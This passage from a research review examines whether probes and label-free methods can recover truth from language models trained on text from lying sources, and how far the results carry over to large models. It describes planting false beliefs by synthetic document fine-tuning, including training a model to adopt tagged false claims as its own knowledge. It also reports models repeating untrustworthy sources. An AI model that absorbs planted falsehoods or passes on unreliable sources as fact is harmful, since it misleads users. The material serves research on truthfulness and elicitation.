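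In a second experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of each review, attributed to an expert called Alice. All the label-free methods returned Alice's opinion. A probe trained with labels worked well in these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the review. The researchers note that the label-free methods may instead have detected only whether the proposed answer repeated the word "positive" or "negative" from Alice's opinion.

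The experiment most like a corpus with lying sources used a character, Alice, who was reliable only on some topics. In the prompt's examples, she classified texts correctly, except those about companies, which she deliberately misclassified. The prompt did not include her answer for the text being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The other label-free methods mostly gave the right answers. Testing the CCS probes only on the other topics would not have revealed the problem.

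These results suggest that label-free methods return whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. The logic built into CCS seems to matter little. In Burns and colleagues' tests, using the direction of greatest variation between the two texts in each pair gave 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as CCS, without using the rule that the probabilities should add up to 1.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes one remedy, which groups the pairs by similarity and adjusts the activations within each group to remove prominent features unrelated to knowledge. In a corpus with lying speakers, this might remove the effect of a speaker's name, but it could not show which group of speakers gives the true version of the facts.

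### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built the kind of test that Burns and colleagues lacked. They took eight open models pretrained on web text and trained a separate copy of each on each of 12 question sets, which gave 96 models. These models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

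The researchers then trained linear probes, mostly on Alice's questions, and tested them on Bob's. They measured how well each probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, and placed the result on a linear scale where 0 is the performance of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and 1 is that of a probe trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions. "Easy" and "hard" are the easiest and hardest quarters of each set.

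| Trained on | Tested on | Best probe with labels | CCS | Direction of greatest variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's questions | Bob's questions | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| All questions from both | Bob's hard questions | not applicable | 0.15 | 0.36 |

On the hard questions, the gap runs from an AUC of 0.53 to 0.87, and the best probe trained with labels reached 0.79. CCS recovered about 71% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions and about 58% when it learned from all the data.

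In the top two rows, even the label-free probes recovered much of the truth where the model's output was systematically wrong, which is encouraging. But the researchers gave those probes only questions that the model answers truthfully, which amounts to knowing which speaker is truthful, and used labels to decide which end of the direction meant "true". In the bottom row, they still gave the probes the right sign but no longer selected the examples, and most of the recovery disappeared.

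A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's questions recovered 98% of the gap, so the truth was available but not prominent enough. The wording of the prompt also mattered. In one model, Mistral 7B, the direction of greatest variation, trained on all questions, recovered 67% of the gap with varied prompts that all ended by asking whether a statement was factually correct. It recovered 35% with the standard prompts and about zero with varied prompts that lacked this ending.

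The one advantage of the label-free probes was that, in the later layers, they rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers when Bob appeared, whereas labelled probes trained on Alice's questions sometimes did. Mallen and colleagues suggest that a labelled probe that also tends not to switch might work best.

Unlike a model trained from scratch on liars, quirky models learned ordinary facts and arithmetic before they learned Bob's errors. Mallen and colleagues considered that such a model might keep a central representation of the truth, or of what a typical person would say, and adjust its output to suit the context. If so, the truth had the advantage of being learned first. If a model learned from truthful and lying speakers at the same time, nothing in the order of training would lead it to represent the lies as an adjustment to the truth.

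### Searching for the most coherent set of answers

More recent methods label many statements together. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues search for the set of "true" and "false" labels that maximises

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}) \;-\; \text{number of contradictions},$$

where $y_i$ is the label of statement $x_i$ and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The sum measures *mutual predictability*, meaning how confidently the model can guess each label from the others. The contradictions come from simple rules that the researcher supplies, such as that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. Without such rules, labelling everything "true" would score well. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps any change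 that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it.

On maths solutions and common misconceptions, Llama 3 models trained on the resulting labels did as well as models trained on correct labels. But when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the method's labels were no better than guesses, because that rule was unrelated to the model's concept of a good poem.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on Llama 3.1 models: CCS, the direction of greatest variation, and a relative of Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For statements by politicians and others, the prompt asked whether each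 statement was correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that a conspiracy theory would usually score badly on coherence, even if it is internally coherent, because it contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. This may hold for a model trained on the web, if most of the relevant text is accurate. But pretraining offers no such protection in the town world, where the liars wrote half of the training text.

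Some methods described as label-free also use labels at another stage. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's activations for the same input under different instructions to find the directions that reflect how the model has to express its answer. This step needs no labels, but the paper then removes those directions from a probe fitted mainly with labels. The removal made the probe more robust. When the question changed from whether an answer was correct to whether it was incorrect, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.650, while the corrected probe scored 0.802.

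### What to expect from each kind of falsehood

There appears to be no published test of a label-free method on a model trained from scratch on a corpus that includes lying sources, although one may exist. Ravfogel and colleagues had suitable models but examined them with probes trained on labelled documents. The predictions below are therefore inferences.

The town world shows which answers mutual predictability would favor. Suppose the documents are unsigned, the model predicts as well as the ideal learner, and the method must choose one answer for each of the 100 facts. It scores each answer by the log probability the model would give it after the other 99, as if one speaker had given them all. If all the answers are true, the model can infer from the other 99 that the speaker is truthful, so each answer gets probability 0.9 and the total score is 100 × ln 0.9, or −10.5.

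A false set scores far worse than the true set if the liars err at random. The other 99 answers then identify an untruthful speaker, who is equally likely to name any of ten towns or rivers, so each answer gets a probability of 0.1 and the total is −230. If the liars are systematic, each of their answers also gets 0.9, and the total equals that of the true set. A set that takes half of its answers from each group scores about −171, so the method would choose one whole version, but the scores would not favor the true one.

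| Kind of falsehood | Score of the true set | Score of a wholly false set | Does the false set contradict the map of towns and rivers? | Answer to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −10.5 | −230 | Depends on the answers chosen | The truth |
| Systematic | −10.5 | −10.5 (the liars' set) | Yes, for all 50 people | Either version, or the truth if the method uses a rule linking towns to rivers |
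| Globally consistent | −10.5 | −10.5 (the liars' set) | No | Either version |

Someone who knows which river flows past which town would have to supply the rule in the middle row. The rule gives less information than an answer key, but it is still information about the world from outside the method.

The number of liars barely affects the scores, because 99 answers outweigh any plausible starting odds, but it affects the search more. When the search has only a few random labels, the model's predictions lean towards the more common version, so with four liars and two truthful speakers the search would probably drift towards the lies.

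CCS is harder to predict, since its result depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations, which cannot be calculated from the text. In signed documents, that feature might be the speaker's name. In unsigned documents with random falsehood, a likely candidate is whether a statement matches what the model has memorised, which Ravfogel and colleagues' models learned to represent. The researcher could then find out which end of the feature means "true" without the key. The ideal learner is more confident about the next answer after a true statement than after a false one, so the end with the more confident predictions should be the true one. With the other two kinds of falsehood, the next answer is equally predictable after either group's version, so confidence does not show which end is true.

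CCS also needs pairs of texts in language the model has learned, but a small model trained only on plain statements has not learned "yes", "no" or "not". Burns and colleagues note that any two mutually exclusive answers can form a pair. Under systematic falsehood, the corpus already contains such answers, because speakers name only two towns for Ada.

To score the method fairly, a researcher could generate many corpora and toss a coin for each to decide which group's version is true. The method must choose the sign itself. If the false version is globally consistent, the method should be right in about half of the corpora. A clearly higher rate would point to a leak, such as shorter names for the true towns.

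A variant could test whether learning the truth first explains the results with quirky models. One model would train on truthful speakers first and on the mixture later, and another would train on the mixture from the beginning. If CCS reliably found the truth only in the first model, the order of training would matter more than the method.

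## How far the results carry over to large language models

Synthetic training text always fits the assumptions built into its generator. In the corpus of Ravfogel and colleagues, a false opening is always followed by a randomly chosen ending, and in the arithmetic corpus every speaker has a name and a fixed reliability. The results carry over to large models only as far as real text contains similar patterns and the models have learned to use them.

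### Falsehoods in real documents

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis depends on false claims clustering in ordinary documents. The "certain-false" labels that Ravfogel and colleagues counted cluster too strongly to be a sampling accident, but they mark denials, not false claims. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who published the labels in *MAVEN-Fact*, told annotators to judge each event using only the document.

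One of their documents reports claims that militants bombed a bus because its owner had refused to pay protection money. The annotators marked the payment as possibly not having happened. If the document had stated the refusal as certain, they would presumably have marked the payment "certain-false", even if the refusal was real.

The documents are also poorly suited to studying lying sources. Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles, but the labels come from *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which took its documents from Wikipedia. A Wikipedia article usually has many authors who correct one another, so it has no single speaker whose reliability a reader could infer. The "certain-false" events probably cluster by subject, since an article about a failed attack or a cancelled tournament will mention several things that did not happen.

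Even at face value, the pattern is weak. About 2.1% of the labelled events are "certain-false", compared with about 4.3% of events that appear in the same document as another "certain-false" event. Knowing one event's label therefore reduces the uncertainty about another's by only about 0.0003 bits. In the artificial corpus with 99% true documents, knowing whether the first statement is true reduces the uncertainty about another statement by 0.08 bits, nearly 300 times as much. The evidence adds up over the 24 or so labelled events in an average document, but a model would still gain much less from it than in the artificial corpus.

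The hypothesis may well hold for conspiracy websites or propaganda. To test it, researchers would need documents that each contain several claims checked against outside evidence.

### Large models in truthful and untruthful contexts

There is better evidence that large models react to false text as the hypothesis predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B sentences about the languages people speak, each after several sentences that were either all true or all false. After two false sentences, the model gave the correct language a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones.

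A model would do this if it treated false sentences as evidence about the rest of the document. But the earlier sentences apparently concerned languages too, so the false ones may only have shown the model that names do not predict languages in this text. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by putting false sentences about geography before a question about languages.

They also steered the model along its truth direction. They subtracted the average activations for false sentences from the average for true ones and added three times the difference to the activations at layer 11. The probability of the correct language tended to rise, even after false sentences. The direction therefore influences the model's answers, but a test on one kind of fact cannot show whether it would influence answers about other kinds.

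Joshi and colleagues tested their persona hypothesis on Alpaca with questions from TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. They trained linear probes on the model's activations as it processed each question, to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The best probe used activations from layer 17 at the end of the question and had a weighted F1 score of about 65%. Probing at the instruction that preceded every question did no better than guessing, and the score rose as the model processed more of the question.

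Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model infers a truthful or untruthful persona before it answers. The effect is modest, though. They report a best accuracy of about 70%, while always predicting an untruthful answer would be right about 61% of the time, if Alpaca's 39% rate of truthful answers on their test questions holds for the whole set. The probe may also have learned which questions are hard for Alpaca. It beat guessing in five of the six largest question categories, so it did not rely only on topic, but questions within a topic also differ in difficulty. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it detects a question's style or a false assumption in it. Either way, the probe predicts the model's own mistakes, not whether a given statement is true.

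In a second experiment, they trained Alpaca further on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, with either true or false answers, and tested it on the rest. The questions share no facts, so learning the answers to some should not help with others. As controls, they trained it on the same number of ordinary questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The last column of the table gives results on 83 BigBench questions about misconceptions.

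| Further training | Truthful on TruthfulQA (automatic judge) | Truthful on TruthfulQA (human judges) | Truthful on BigBench misconceptions (human judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Neither control made the model more truthful, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. The gain also appeared when the training questions left out whole categories, such as misconceptions. Training on a fifth of TruthfulQA, about 160 questions, worked as well as training on four fifths.

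The improvement may still be specific to TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues note that many of its questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. A model could learn to contradict the question without becoming more truthful in general. Training on ordinary trivia would not teach it to do this. The BigBench questions are a better test. On them, training on true answers raised the score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points on each figure. Training on false answers lowered the score by almost 24 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that untruthfulness spreads to new questions than that truthfulness does.

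### Falsehoods planted by fine-tuning

In all these tests, the researchers did not control what the models had already learned. Researchers can control part of it by writing documents in which a false claim is true and training a large model on them, a method called *synthetic document fine-tuning*. *Believe It or Not* applied it to Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 invented documents for each claim and as many ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from the plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). In the town world, this would be like a corpus in which every new document about Ada repeats the same lie.

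The trained models used most of the claims when they wrote code or estimated quantities that depended on them. Telling the models that they had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense lowered their belief in the claims only slightly.

To see how the models represented the claims, the researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the planted claims. Except for the most absurd claims, the probe usually classified the planted falsehood as true and the correct alternative as false. A truth direction in a large model can therefore match the training text even when the text is wrong, as expected from the small-model experiments.

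A stricter probe did find traces of the falsehoods. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 claims they had not trained it on. They then trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics to tell true claims from false ones, and tested each probe on the remaining topic. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of five about earlier events that the model could plausibly have been wrong about.

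The researchers caution that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves a statement. Their invented documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and one probe responded partly to how normal a statement was.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used another method to look for signs of disbelief. They translated the activations in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. After the model was trained on invented documents about one claim, these words appeared only weakly for that claim, but they still appeared for other false claims. In the original model, they appeared for false claims that the researchers put in the prompt. The standard probe in *Believe It or Not*, by contrast, mostly classified false claims as true when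 a convincing prompt had asserted them. The two studies used different models and prompts, so it is unclear why their results differ, but a researcher who relied on only one of these methods could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Training a model on a single false claim can also damage its knowledge of unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether names were real or fictional. The list included real things, well-known fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and names the researchers had made up. After training on documents about one false claim, the models were worse at telling the real names from the others.

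### Marks of reliability in large models

Large models might resist planted falsehoods better if the documents looked unreliable. The earlier experiments with source labels suggest that this depends on whether the training text shows how reliable the source has been. Models absorbed less from text tagged with a source that had a bad record, while naming famous or invented institutions made little difference.

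A model can also learn to accept falsehoods that carry a mark. Sutradhar and Roger put false claims in a tag at the start of training examples, each followed by a document that treated the claim as true. They mixed in some true claims so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. After training, they put new false claims in the tag and counted how often the model relied on them as its own knowledge without mentioning the tag. The rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

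When a false claim appeared inside the tag, words for falsehood almost disappeared from the model's activations. Outside the tag, they were less prominent than in the original model but still present. In the terms of the source-label experiments, the tag is a source with a perfect record, because its claims always predict the document that follows. The model learned to accept these claims although most were false. It believed them less strongly than after training on one claim alone, and it backed down more often when a user objected. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the effect was smaller on two public collections of false facts.

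Prompts often include text from dubious sources, for example when a model searches the web. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of sources such as Encyclopedia Britannica, Reddit, 4chan and fan fiction. Because the subjects were invented, the models could not answer from memory. Each document had a web address or the label "unknown", and the prompt told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the range of error rates across sources or pairs of sources.

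| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only an untrustworthy source has the answer | 99–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Give the reliable source's answer when a less reliable one contradicts it | 10–34% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| Write a summary without facts from the less reliable source | 20–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

When two sources disagreed, the models often preferred the more reliable one, and they could identify it when asked. But most of them repeated an untrustworthy source when it was the only one with an answer. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that a document was fan fiction and needed corroboration, then included a grant programme from it in its summary. Models that reason before answering did better on most tasks, but larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family.

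These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the error rates may be outdated. The tests were also easier than real research in one respect, since each question involved at most two relevant documents. When Ahdritz and Kleiman used pairs of real news articles, whose styles were more alike, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 20% to 29%.

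### What the tests on large models cannot settle

In the small-model experiments, a model learns from truthful and lying speakers at the same time. In the planted-falsehood experiments, Llama 3.3 had already learned from the web and been trained as an assistant before it read any invented documents. It then read about 20 million tokens on one claim, almost as much text as Ravfogel and colleagues used in their whole main training run, which covered 512 facts. Most of the belief appeared after 1 to 5 million tokens. These experiments show that a large body of consistent text can override earlier knowledge, but they do not test what happens when true and false accounts compete throughout training.

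In the experiments on absurd claims, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Across 24 planted claims, the probability that the model gave the false answer before training predicted much of the variation in how well the planting worked (R² of about 0.6 on most measures). Llama had already learned much that depends on the real law of gravity, and the invented documents could not change all of it. Only a corpus whose facts constrain one another, as in the town world, could reproduce this conflict, and most small corpora lack such facts.

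The arithmetic models and Ravfogel and colleagues' small models learn only to predict the text of their corpora, whereas developers train an assistant further to answer in a particular manner. Alpaca's answers changed greatly after training on about 160 questions, which is far too little text to teach it the facts needed to answer other questions. This later training can thus make a large model's answers more or less truthful without much change in what it learned from the web, and a probe trained beforehand may not work as well afterwards. Researchers could test this in a small model by training it, once it has learned its corpus, to answer like one of the speakers in that corpus, then checking whether the truth direction still separates the same true and false statements.
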